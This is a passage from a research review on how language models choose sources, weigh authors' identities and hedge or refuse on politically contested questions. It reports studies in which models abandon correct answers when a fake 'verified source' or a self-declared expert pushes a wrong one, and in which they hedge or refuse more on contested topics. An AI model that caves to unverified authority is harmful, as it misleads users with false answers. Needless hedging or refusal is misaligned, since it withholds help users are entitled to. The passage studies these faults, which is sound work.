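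The wording of the question had a larger effect than the outlet names. GPT-4o's index rose to 24.4 when the researchers based each question on the left-leaning article alone, and fell to −6.7 when they used the right-leaning article. The figures only partly support Dai and colleagues' claim that the effect of outlet names persists with such questions. On left-leaning questions, showing the names moved all five models' citations to the left. On right-leaning questions, it moved two models' citations to the left and two to the right, and made no difference to the fifth. Some models may be choosing outlets that match the question's politics.

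Two prompts asking for unbiased citations strengthened the lean towards left-leaning outlets in nearly every case. Neither prompt defined an unbiased citation. If a model associates left-leaning outlets with neutral reporting, asking it to be neutral could make it cite them more.

Dai and colleagues also used six standard search programs to rank the same articles. With names shown, these programs scored between −2.8 and 1.6, so most of the lean in this experiment came from the language models' choices. Commercial search engines use many other signals, such as a site's popularity, and could add their own lean.

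### What deployed systems cite

Audits of commercial systems give researchers less control, but they show what users receive. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed 366,087 citations in answers that 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google gave to real users' questions. About 9 per cent were to news outlets, and a few outlets received most of these citations. The models cited left-leaning outlets much more often than right-leaning ones, and rarely cited outlets with low credibility ratings. The news outlet cited most often was Reuters for OpenAI's models, the BBC for Perplexity's, and indiatimes.com, the *Times of India* group's website, for Google's.

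Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. They asked three models for the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week and compared the lists with Google News. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned slightly further left. All three listed fewer outlets per topic, averaging between 11 and 15 compared with nearly 20 for Google News, although Gemini's gap could have been due to chance. Claude also returned more pages from government bodies and campaign groups, such as the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union.

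The two findings are compatible because the studies use different baselines. A list can contain mostly left-leaning outlets and still be to the right of Google News, and earlier audits that Yang reviews found that Google tends to show left-leaning sources. The studies also define leaning differently. Yang classifies an outlet by whether registered Democrats or Republicans share its links on Twitter, while Minici and colleagues use ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

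Neither audit separates the two stages of selection. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) tried to separate them in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* by comparing citations with ordinary search results. They asked three models for the positions of five US and eight Japanese parties and sorted the sources by publisher type. The US results for the governing Republicans differed greatly from those for the other parties.

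| Share of citations from the party's own website | Republican Party | Four other US parties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 21.3% |

A party's own website is good evidence of what the party says it wants, but weak evidence that its policies work. On this measure, the answers about Republicans relied more on other people's accounts. For Claude, the search results seem to explain this. On questions about Republicans, the share of party pages in its citations differed from the share in the search results by an average of 0.3 percentage points. For GPT-5, the difference was 22 points for Republicans and 39 for the others. However, the companies do not disclose which search engines their models use, so Mochizuki and Noguchi substituted Brave, and GPT-5 may have received different results.

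The US figures also cannot show whether the difference comes from holding power, from being Republican or from being a large party. The comparison group contains the Democrats and three small parties that journalists rarely cover, so there is less news about those parties' positions for a search to find. Japan offers a better comparison, with two governing parties and six in opposition. The link between being in government and the types of source cited was weaker there, at 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 in the United States. Telling the models that the user was progressive, conservative or uninterested in politics made almost no difference in either country.

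### Reliability, leaning or availability

Researchers disagree more about what a model's preference for some outlets means than about whether it exists. A model might favour an outlet because of its reliability, its politics or how easy its pages are to reach.

The availability of sources clearly affects which ones deployed systems cite. Many reputable publishers block the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith et al., 2026) compared ordinary Google results with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above them. Sites that block Google's AI crawler appeared less often in the Overviews, even though the Overviews can still read them. If left- and right-leaning publishers block crawlers at different rates, a model's citations could lean one way even if the model treated them alike. But availability can't explain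 the laboratory results, because Khan et al. and Dai et al. gave the models every article.

Some evidence suggests that models choose sources for their reliability. In the experiment with research papers, models chose a version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the subject was medicine, but only 19 per cent when it was computer vision. A reader who knew the journal would do much the same. A good reputation can also be a legitimate reason to prefer one of two identical news stories, since the text doesn't show whether anyone checked the facts. Reputation matters less when both articles report the same official statistic, as in one of Dai and colleagues' examples, where CNN and Fox both report that the US economy added 216,000 jobs. Either article would support the answer equally well, so a preference between them would affect which outlet the reader visits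 but not the quality of the evidence.

A model's average preference for left-leaning outlets doesn't show whether it favors them for their reliability or their politics. Suppose that in a sample of 20 outlets, seven of the ten on the left are reliable but only three of the ten on the right are. Two hypothetical models compare identical articles attributed to different outlets, covering every pair in the sample.

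| Outlet named on the article | Number of outlets | Wins with model A | Wins with model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning, reliable | 7 | 60% | 54% |
| Left-leaning, unreliable | 3 | 40% | 54% |
| Right-leaning, reliable | 3 | 60% | 46% |
| Right-leaning, unreliable | 7 | 40% | 46% |

Both models choose left-leaning outlets 54 per cent of the time on average and right-leaning ones 46 per cent. But model A chooses only by reliability and model B only by politics, a difference the researcher can see by comparing outlets of equal reliability. To measure availability as well, the researcher would need to know which sites each system could reach, and could track how often the systems cited an outlet before and after it blocked or admitted an AI crawler.

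The difficulty is deciding which outlets are reliable. Minici and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and from a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain by discussion. Claude's sources were slightly less reliable than those of Google News according to Media Bias/Fact Check, but more reliable according to the Wikipedia list. The two sets of ratings cover different outlets, which may explain part of the disagreement.

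Ratings also leave out most of the web. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing. Media Bias/Fact Check had ratings for only 9 to 29 per cent of the sites each engine returned. A few sites can dominate such a comparison. Bing ranked as the most credible engine, partly because it often returned its own pages, which had a high rating.

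A more basic objection is that the raters may have political views too. If they mark right-leaning outlets down unfairly, a model that repeats their judgement will appear to choose sources by reliability, and the comparison in the table will not detect the political bias. But outlets on one side may in fact make more mistakes, and ignoring that for the sake of balance would also be a double standard. Reporting results under several ratings helps only if the raters do not all share a bias.

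A better test would use sources whose accuracy anyone can check. Some opinion pollsters work mainly for one party, and their final polls can be compared with election results. A researcher could put different pollsters' names on the same poll and see whether the weight a model gives the poll depends on the pollster's past errors or on its clients. For news, fact-checkers from both sides could check a random sample of each outlet's claims without knowing which outlet made them.

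### Contested against neutral questions

No published study appears to directly compare the sources a model chooses on contested questions with those it chooses on neutral ones. The news and party tests above can show whether a model treats the two sides differently, but not whether it treats contested topics differently from neutral ones.

The closest evidence comes from Grossman and colleagues, whose queries included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, and 1,000 explanatory questions, such as what switches a protein on or off. For each question, they compared two lists of sources by dividing the number that appeared on both by the number that appeared on either. The overlap between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results averaged 24 per cent on debate questions and 21 per cent on explanatory ones. For the Gemini chatbot, the figures were 11 and 14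 per cent. The differences between question types are small and in opposite directions, and overlap does not measure whether the substituted sources were better or worse.

Grossman and colleagues also report that the AI systems relied on less credible sources for political and other sensitive queries. The systems also returned fewer government and university sites than ordinary search did across the main set of queries, so the pattern may not be specific to politics.

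In the experiment with identical content, ten of the twelve models had stronger preferences among news outlets than among journals and conferences. This could mean that names matter more when the subject is political, or that the news outlets differed more in quality. The outlets ranged from Reuters to Breitbart, while the journals and conferences were all leading ones in their fields.

Other audits have some relevant data but do not compare the sources used for contested and uncontested questions. Zhang and colleagues included 2,281 controversial questions among their 55,936 queries, but pooled them with the rest in their main results. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) covers ten AI search platforms and divides questions by the kind of evidence they call for, such as product comparisons or technical facts. A comparison would also need to match questions by subject, because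 sources depend heavily on it. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), the film database IMDB appeared in 61 per cent of ordinary Google results for entertainment queries, and the broadcaster ESPN in 43 per cent of those for sport.

A direct test would need pairs of questions, one contested and one neutral, that the same kinds of source could answer. The minimum wage and prostate cancer screening could form one pair, since research reviews, official statistics, campaign groups and news reports cover both. Suppose research reviews made up 30 per cent of the search results for each question. If they also made up 30 per cent of the citations on screening but only 10 per cent of those on the minimum wage, the model would have selected against research reviews on the contested question but not on the neutral one.

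## Testing reliance on authority and on who is speaking

An outlet's name can affect which article a model chooses, and an author's name can affect how it rates an argument. To measure the effect of an author's name, a researcher changes only the name on a text and collects each rating in a fresh conversation. A version with no author shows whether a name raises or lowers the rating. If ratings differ more between versions than between repeated runs of the same version, the name is responsible. The difference may still be justified, because who makes a claim can be evidence of whether it is true.

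### One statement, ten attributions

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran a test of this kind. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statements to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, or a language model.

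When no author was named, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of writer and rater. Naming a person from China as the author lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's average by 6.2 percentage points across all topics and by 24.4 points on the three international relations topics. On those three topics, the average fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2, 2.6 for o3-mini and 4.5 for Mistral, though Mistral's drop could be chance.

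The most extreme example is a statement Grok 2 wrote in favour of Taiwan's independence. DeepSeek Reasoner gave it 85 per cent agreement when told the author was "a person" and 0 per cent when told the author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the zero was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, which holds that Taiwan is part of China. The average drops in agreement were much smaller.

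Germani and Spitale call the pattern an anti-Chinese bias. They argue that it arises because the models expect people to share their government's position and mark a statement down when it departs from that position, rather than from hostility. Several results fit this explanation. Grok 2 gave 95 per cent agreement to a statement supporting universal public healthcare when it came from "a person" and 0 per cent when it came from "a person from the USA", because the statement didn't match the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements from a Chinese author than with anonymous ones. On environmental topics, Chinese authors received no visible penalty.

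If the explanation is right, DeepSeek Reasoner judged whether a Chinese author would have made the statement instead of judging the statement itself, so it was not requiring stronger evidence from Chinese authors. The description "a person from China" is also a poor guide to anyone's opinion about Taiwan, since it covers more than a billion people and gives no information about what the particular author has written or done.

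### A gap that depends on the argument

Loi looked for the same pattern with named politicians and organisations. In an exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o rated the strength of policy arguments from 0 to 1, usually under seven attributions in a single conversation. Claude counted an unexpected position against one politician and in favour of another when rating two arguments about Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. It lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken, co-chair of the centre-left SPD, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. It raised its rating of an argument for reforming the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister, because support from a fiscal conservative suggested that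 the economic case was severe.

Using a single conversation was a weakness of the audit, because earlier ratings stayed in the model's context. In two runs with one argument about AI regulation, Claude's ratings varied by 0.25 and 0.30. In a third run, the auditing program deleted the earlier answers before each new attribution, and the ratings varied by only 0.03. The comparison is rough because the requests in that run also had a different layout, but some of the variation probably came from the model comparing each source with the previous one.

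Loi then ran a preregistered study, requesting each rating separately. It used three pairs of opposing texts, on US policy on AI, the German debt brake and Swiss nuclear energy. Five chat models and an evaluation system called Jev produced 2,976 usable ratings. Loi leads with a result from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and the College Republicans, a student group.

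| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The interaction is the difference between the two gaps:

(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301

If Sol preferred the College Republicans and added 0.10 to anything they wrote, the gap would be −0.10 for both arguments and the interaction would be zero. If the civil-rights text were better written and deserved 0.20 more, both ratings in its row would rise by 0.20 and the gap in that row would stay the same. The two effects together would still give an interaction of zero, so something about the pairing of source and argument must have affected the rating to produce the figure of −0.301.

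Compression near the top of the rating scale would shrink a constant preference on a highly rated text, but it does not easily explain this result. The rating of 0.74 is well below 1, and compression could not have reversed the gap. However, the reversal was only 0.021, which is small enough to be chance.

The interaction doesn't rule out a preference for one source either. The four ratings fit two explanations equally well. Sol may lower its rating by a fixed amount, about 0.15, whenever an argument doesn't fit its source, and also have a preference of about 0.13 for the College Republicans. Or it may lower its rating for an unexpected argument only when the source is CODEPINK. The second explanation would be a difference by side, but one pair of groups and one pair of texts can't establish it.

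The study also cannot show which rating was unusual, because it had no version without a named author. A rating of 0.64 for the anonymous national-security argument would have meant that Sol marked the text down for CODEPINK, while a rating of 0.36 would have meant that it marked the text up for the College Republicans.

The pattern also appeared in other comparisons. Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each had an interaction larger than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev stayed below 0.05 in every comparison that included them, but this doesn't prove that sources have no effect on them. The named groups differ in fame, expertise and reputation as well as in expected position. Sonnet 4.5 treated the far-right AfD and the Junge Liberale, a liberal youth organisation, differently even though both are on the same side of the debt-brake debate, so a single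 penalty for leaving one's political side can't explain all the results. All six texts were about disputed policies, so the study can't show whether sources matter more on contested questions than on neutral ones.

### When the speaker is evidence

A press release on idw, a German science news service, about Germani and Spitale's study advises users to ask a question with and without the source and to suspect bias if the answer changes. Loi also treats comparisons that hold the argument fixed as a way to measure how sensitive a model is to sources, but argues that a model that ignored sources altogether would throw away evidence. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it, but most claims are testimony that the reader can't check directly. How much weight that testimony deserves depends partly on what the speaker knows and stands to lose.

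The clearest case is testimony against the speaker's own interest. An association of restaurant owners has a reason to say that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, whether or not it does. Suppose the association would say so 95 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the statement should raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50 per cent to only 54. Suppose also that the association would say the increase does *not* reduce employment 20 per cent of the time if that were true and 2 per cent of the time if it were false. The ratio for that statement is 10, so it should raise the reader's confidence that employment would not fall from 50 per cent to 91.

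Loi sets several conditions on this inference. The speaker must really have said it, and saying it must disadvantage them in a way that bears on their honesty or knowledge. Some apparent concessions don't disadvantage the speaker at all, and persuasion manuals advise admitting a weakness first because audiences then trust the rest. The expectation about what a speaker would normally say should also come from a record of statements and commitments, which a description like "a person from China" doesn't provide.

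The consequences of disagreeing with one's own side can also differ between the two sides of a dispute. A conservative institute that supports a carbon tax may lose donors, while an environmental group that supports nuclear power may lose members, and these losses may not be equal. A model could therefore give the two statements different weight without applying a double standard, but only if it had a reason specific to these organisations. It would be applying a double standard if, without such reasons, it credited every conservative who disagreed with their own side and doubted every environmentalist who did.

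Sol gave the argument for a national-security approach to AI a lower rating when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. That is not obviously justified. If an anti-war group really had argued for such an approach, its support should have counted for more than that of a group likely to favour one anyway. Sol's written evaluation questioned whether CODEPINK had made the argument at all. It was right to, since the attribution was invented for the experiment, but doubt about who made an argument doesn't show a flaw in the argument itself.

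### Three questions in one score

Loi argues that one score can combine three judgements. A low score for the national-security argument could mean that CODEPINK probably didn't write it, that CODEPINK is unreliable on national security, or that the argument is weak.

| Question | What bears on it | Effect on the argument's score |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attribution credible? | The group's published positions and where the text appeared | None |
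| Is the speaker reliable on this subject? | Expertise, past accuracy, interests and costs | Only through premises that rest on the speaker's word |
| Is the argument good? | Its logic, its evidence and the objections it answers | Direct |

A name can legitimately affect the score in the middle row. If an argument relies on official employment figures, the speaker's reliability hardly matters, because anyone can look the figures up. If it relies on the speaker's own unpublished survey of 400 employers, the reader has to decide whether to trust the survey. A researcher could write both versions of an argument and test each under the same two names. If the model uses sources sensibly, its scores should differ greatly between the names on the survey version and almost not at all on the version with public figures. A similar gap on both would suggest that the name also affects how the model rates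 the logic.

Asking the three questions in separate conversations would also help. Germani and Spitale asked only for "agreement", without specifying what the model should agree with. If DeepSeek Reasoner had rated a Chinese author as unlikely but the case for Taiwan's independence as just as strong as before, its answers would not have shown that it rated the same argument by two standards. Doubts about the speaker may still influence the score for the argument, but separate scores make any such influence measurable.

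### Verified sources and self-declared experts

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested how models respond when they are told that an authority has the answer but are given no argument for it. They first recorded which trivia questions eight models answered correctly. They then added either a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" or a message in which the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer.

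The note about a verified source changed between 45 and 88 per cent of the correct answers in all eight models except Gemini 3.1 Pro. In most models the supposed expert had less effect than the source. The five models with downloadable weights also received versions of the note with weaker wording, and they changed their answers least often when it was only a hedged suggestion. A neutral factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9 per cent of answers, so the extra text alone does not explain the changes.

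The comparison between source and user is imperfect, because "pretty sure" is less certain than "the answer is". But Kumar and Chopra also altered the models' internal activity. In Qwen3.5, removing a pattern associated with source notes reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and with wrong users by 17. Removing a pattern associated with users reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. A model that has learned not to flatter its users may therefore still defer to a document, so researchers have to test the two tendencies separately.

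Deferring to a verified source can be right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model is 80 per cent confident in one of them, and verified sources are right 95 per cent of the time. If such a source gives the other answer, the model's odds on its original answer should fall from 4:1 to 4:19, so it should switch. But the models in this experiment had no evidence of verification except the word "verified", which anyone can type. A fairer test would tell the model how often the source had been right, as Tappin and colleagues did with their human participants.

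Claimed expertise can strongly affect models' answers in other settings. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a test in which users pressed models to give wrong answers about medical images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46 per cent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59 per cent. Both models are from early 2025. Posing as a senior physician was the most effective form of pressure. A doctor's opinion on a medical image deserves some weight, unless the image plainly contradicts it.

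### Institutions, formats and labels

Real documents signal authority through their appearance as well as their authors. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, using deep-research systems, which search the web repeatedly and write a long report. They gave the systems documents supporting a false conclusion and varied the format of the text and the standing of the institution named as its source. The table shows how often the final report adopted the false conclusion, with the open-source figures averaged over six set-ups.

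| Document | Open-source systems | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-standing institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium-standing institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low-standing institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high-standing institution | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high-standing institution | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high-standing institution | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open-source systems, changing a paper to a social media post reduced adoption by 23.5 points, while changing a high-standing institution to a low-standing one reduced it by 14.8. In Gemini Deep Research, the change in standing had the larger effect, reducing adoption by 46 points, compared with 26 for the change in format.

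Preferring papers is sensible when the format reflects peer review, but a language model wrote these documents and could easily imitate the format. Some of the 23.5 points could also reflect what looked like better evidence, because a text in the style of a paper is likely to describe methods and data that a short post leaves out.

The systems were capable of doing better. When Zhu and colleagues asked five models with web search, including the three behind the open-source systems, to check each document, the models had classified every one as misleading. The same models accepted many of the false conclusions when asked to write a report. A model's evidential standard can therefore depend on whether it is asked to check, and a test that asks directly may make the standard look stricter than it is in ordinary use.

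Labelling text only as written by a person or an AI appears to have much less effect on models. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people and three models rated the logic of online comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma. Each participant saw one of four labels, or none. People rated the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 when they were labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written, and 2.40 with no label. Their ratings of sound comments barely changed.

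The labels made no such difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5. This result can be reconciled with Loi's because Nahar and colleagues deliberately left out politically charged material, and the labels "human" and "AI" don't suggest what an author thinks about digital rights or culture. In Germani and Spitale's data, too, saying only that a language model had written the statements changed each model's average agreement by less than one point, compared with naming no author. The large effects in both studies of political arguments came from labels that implied a position on the question. Researchers could test this directly by attributing fallacious arguments to Loi's named groups, first on subjects where the groups have no known position and then on subjects where they do.

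### Appeals to experts in a model's own answers

These experiments measure how a model responds to authority, but none counts how often a model appeals to experts or consensus in its own answers. Such a count would show whether models use phrases like "most economists believe" more often in answers about the minimum wage than in answers about daylight saving time.

The count should separate appeals to experts that cite evidence from those that don't. An answer that names a survey of economists, gives the percentages and explains the main studies uses expert opinion as one piece of evidence. An answer that says only "experts agree" leaves the reader to take the conclusion on trust. Suppose a model makes 200 claims about wages and 200 about clocks, and appeals to experts in 60 of the claims about wages and 30 of those about clocks, a ratio of two to one. If 45 of the appeals about wages and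 5 of those about clocks name no survey, institution or study, the ratio of unsupported appeals is nine to one, a much larger difference than the simple count shows.

Some of the difference could arise because models have more expert opinion to cite on contested questions. Pollsters are more likely to survey economists about a policy that politicians are fighting over. The researcher should therefore choose neutral questions on which surveys or professional guidelines also exist, or give the model equivalent surveys on both subjects. The researcher should also check each appeal to expert opinion against the survey, because exaggerating a consensus is a worse fault than citing one without figures.

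Testing whether a model defers to experts more readily when they support one side requires questions on which expert agreement is unwelcome to different groups. Scientists broadly agree that human activity is warming the climate, which many conservatives dispute, and that approved genetically modified foods are safe to eat, which many environmental campaigners dispute. A model might treat the consensus as decisive on climate but present the safety of modified foods as a debate between scientists and campaigners. If the evidence and the level of agreement were comparable, the model would be deferring to experts only when their conclusion suited one side.

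## Testing hedging, caveats and refusals

A model can also commit to less on a contested question by qualifying its statements, adding the other side's case without being asked, or declining to answer. All of these can be the right response to weak evidence. To tell whether a model responds in these ways too often, or for only one side, a researcher needs a way to measure the responses and an estimate of how uncertain the question is.

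### Measuring a hedge

The crudest measure is whether an answer contains any hedge. The audit in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, described earlier, uses this measure and flags disputed subjects, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation throughout the body, if more than 33 per cent of answers contain no word from a list of hedges.

This measure counts an answer as hedged if it contains at least one listed word, so longer answers are more likely to count. If each sentence has a 3 per cent chance of containing a listed word, 26 per cent of ten-sentence answers will count as hedged, compared with 70 per cent of forty-sentence answers. A model that writes longer answers about politics will therefore look more cautious about politics, even if it hedges the same share of its sentences as on other topics. The audit also tests only for overconfidence, so a model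 that hedged every sentence would pass.

Reports from auditing models often describe patterns that don't exist. *Reliable Behavior Discovery* tried several existing methods on five tasks, including hedging, and tested each reported pattern again on 100 new questions. Without a statistical correction, an estimated 40 to 95 per cent of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. A claim that a model is evasive about immigration therefore needs a second test on new questions.

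Counting hedges from a word list also doesn't show whether a hedge was warranted. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) adds a separate judgement of whether each hedge applies to a supported claim, an overstated one or a matter of interpretation. The word "may" weakens a well-supported claim in "Vaccines may reduce cases of measles", but "A higher minimum wage may destroy millions of jobs" would be overstated without it.

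Another approach is to grade how an answer treats opposing views. Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, asked seven models whether people from 205 national and ethnic groups should have various human rights. An answer counted as hedged if it gave an opposing view equal weight, mentioned one but played it down, or only alluded to one. Raising an opposing view to refute it didn't count as hedging, nor did describing how well a country protects the right in practice. The researchers also recorded whether each answer as a whole meant yes.

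GPT-4.1 Mini left out the word "yes" at least once for 82.5 per cent of the groups, but when its answers were graded by meaning rather than by matching words, it failed to affirm a right for only 11.1 per cent.

### Hedging and real uncertainty

More hedging on contested questions is a fault only if it exceeds the real uncertainty, and hedges are a weak sign of uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 per cent, so hedges were somewhat informative. But given one right and one wrong answer, someone using only how certain each sounded would pick out the wrong one 56 per cent of the time.

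The models also seldom explained what was uncertain. Some questions left out the person, place or thing they referred to, so the models had to guess. They first stated their assumption or pointed out the gap in only 27 of 471 answers to such questions.

A model's answers to neutral questions can show how it hedges when politics is absent. Suppose a model hedges 10 per cent of the neutral claims it nearly always gets right, 25 per cent of the neutral claims it gets wrong three times in ten, and 30 per cent of the contested claims it nearly always gets right. The difficulty of the questions can't explain why it hedges the contested claims most, because it gets them right more often than the harder neutral claims.

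This comparison requires questions with known answers, which purely moral questions lack. Two sample answers in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) illustrate the problem. A Claude model asked about abortion said that reasonable people disagree and offered medical, legal and ethical information instead of a position. A GPT model asked whether "we are the last generation who can address this climate change" called itself neutral, but added that scientists stress the urgency of the next decade or two and that "last" is not strictly accurate.

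The study labels both answers neutral, but the GPT model's answer corrects a specific exaggeration, and a reader can check the correction. The Claude model's answer justifies its neutrality only by citing the disagreement and the complexity of the subject. No measurement could show whether the model is too reserved about abortion, but a researcher could test whether it is equally reserved about hard moral questions that don't divide organised groups, such as whether to break a promise to a dying parent. If it gives a firm view on the promise but none on abortion, its reserve follows public controversy more closely than moral difficulty.

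### Contested topics and neutral ones

Few studies compare hedging on contested and neutral questions directly, but several measure how often models take a position. *IssueBench* (2025) tests writing assistance on 212 issues. When the prompts favoured no side, GPT-4o-mini had a consistent stance on 180 of them. It wrote favourably or unfavourably about 111 of these, and usually treated the other 69, which were politically contested, neutrally or ambivalently. Nearly all the issues in the test lack a social consensus, so disagreement alone doesn't explain the neutrality.

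Models were much less neutral on a different set of questions. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested them on issues that often divide members of the same ideological camp, such as the legal status of sex work and the future of nuclear power. Both large and small models rarely chose the neutral point on a five-point scale. They were often incoherent, but the positions they did take were remarkably similar across models.

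Perhaps models are more neutral on disputes between the left and the right than on disputes within each side. The two studies are too different to establish this. *IssueBench* examined free writing, while the neutral point on Nikolaev's scale means indifference between two options, so the scale has no answer for the view that both cases are strong but the evidence is inconclusive.

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) measured consistency rather than hedging, and found that chat models answered more consistently on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on the uncontroversial topics, while GPT-4o was only about 17 per cent more consistent. If a model's answer about euthanasia changes with the wording of the question, a hedge is more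 accurate than a firm statement. Some extra hedging on moral controversies may therefore reflect instability in the model's answers.

Uncertainty explains Claude Opus 4's neutral answers less well. On 19 of the debates used by Triedman and Shmatikov, the model took neither side in more than 30 per cent of its answers when the prompt contained no arguments. When the prompt contained balanced arguments from both sides, it almost always took a side. Balanced arguments give little reason for greater certainty, so the model probably didn't stay neutral for lack of evidence. It may have treated the longer prompt as a request to judge the arguments supplied, which is easier to answer without seeming to volunteer an opinion.

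### Human rights

Javed and colleagues tested models on human rights because they regard hedging on that topic as a fault. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights applies to everyone, so in their view a model should affirm each right for every group. They asked the models 23 questions about each group's civil and political rights.

How much the models hedged depended on the right in question. No model hedged about slavery or torture. Models hedged most about the right to take part in elections, and most often failed to affirm the right to return to one's country. They also hedged more about property, protest and displacement than about most other rights. Models therefore gave weaker support to rights at the centre of current political conflicts than to rights that few governments openly dispute, which looks like a difference by topic.

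Some of these hedges are easier to defend than others. In one answer about the right of return, a model noted that states sometimes dispute who qualifies as a citizen, which is a real legal uncertainty. It also gave a government's case against return, which included concerns about national security and illegal immigration. For another group, the same model simply affirmed the right and cited the relevant treaties. If a government's security concerns count against return in one case, the model should at least consider them in the other.

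Hedging was rare overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6 per cent of the groups, and the other six models did so for 2.4 to 10.7 per cent. Each group had 23 questions, so a model that hedged at random in only 1.5 per cent of its answers would reach 28.6 per cent.

Javed and colleagues report that hedging depended significantly on the group in four of the seven models. They conclude that the group's identity mattered more than whether it was stateless or in conflict, because identity had a higher Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1. That comparison is unreliable because Cramér's V rises with the number of categories. With 205 groups and 4,738 answers, chance produces a value of about √(204 / 4738), or 0.21, and the values for identity ranged from 0.20 to 0.31. For statelessness, which has only two categories, chance produces about 0.015, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's value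 was 0.081. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is clear evidence of unequal treatment, but the figures don't show that identity mattered more than statelessness.

Adding "Given their history" to the start of the questions also increased hedging in every model. The phrase supplies no historical fact, so it gives no new reason to doubt that a group should have the right. It may suggest to a model that the user expects a discussion of the conflict.

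### Paired requests from opposing sides

Researchers usually test whether a model treats the two sides of an issue differently by writing a pair of requests that mirror each other. *VAL-Bench* (2025) contains 115,000 such pairs, taken from Wikipedia's sections on controversies, and checks whether a model keeps the same position when the framing switches sides. A model that refused every request would never contradict itself, so a consistency score means little without the rates of hedging and refusal.

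Anthropic's Paired Prompts test, released in November 2025, has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A pair might ask for the case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the case for the Republicans'. The tasks include essays, stories, jokes and summaries of research, and a model judge scores three things:

- Even-handedness: whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
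- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer includes caveats or the other side's arguments.
- Refusals: whether the model declines the task.

In the original results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66. Small gaps are hard to interpret because the models ran under different conditions. Both Claude models had a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

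Opus 4.1 included opposing perspectives in 46 per cent of its answers and refused 5 per cent of requests. These rates are averages over left and right, so they could mask a difference between the two. The even-handedness score should detect a large difference, but separate rates for each side would also reveal smaller ones. Anthropic says it wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Testing whether Claude does this would also require separate rates for topics with and without a consensus.

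According to *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, OpenAI's 2025 evaluation of political bias scores single answers for five kinds of bias and has no paired measure of helpfulness. Scoring one answer at a time can reveal needless caveats, but it can't show whether the model would have added the same caveats when answering the opposing request.

### The Center for AI Safety's benchmark

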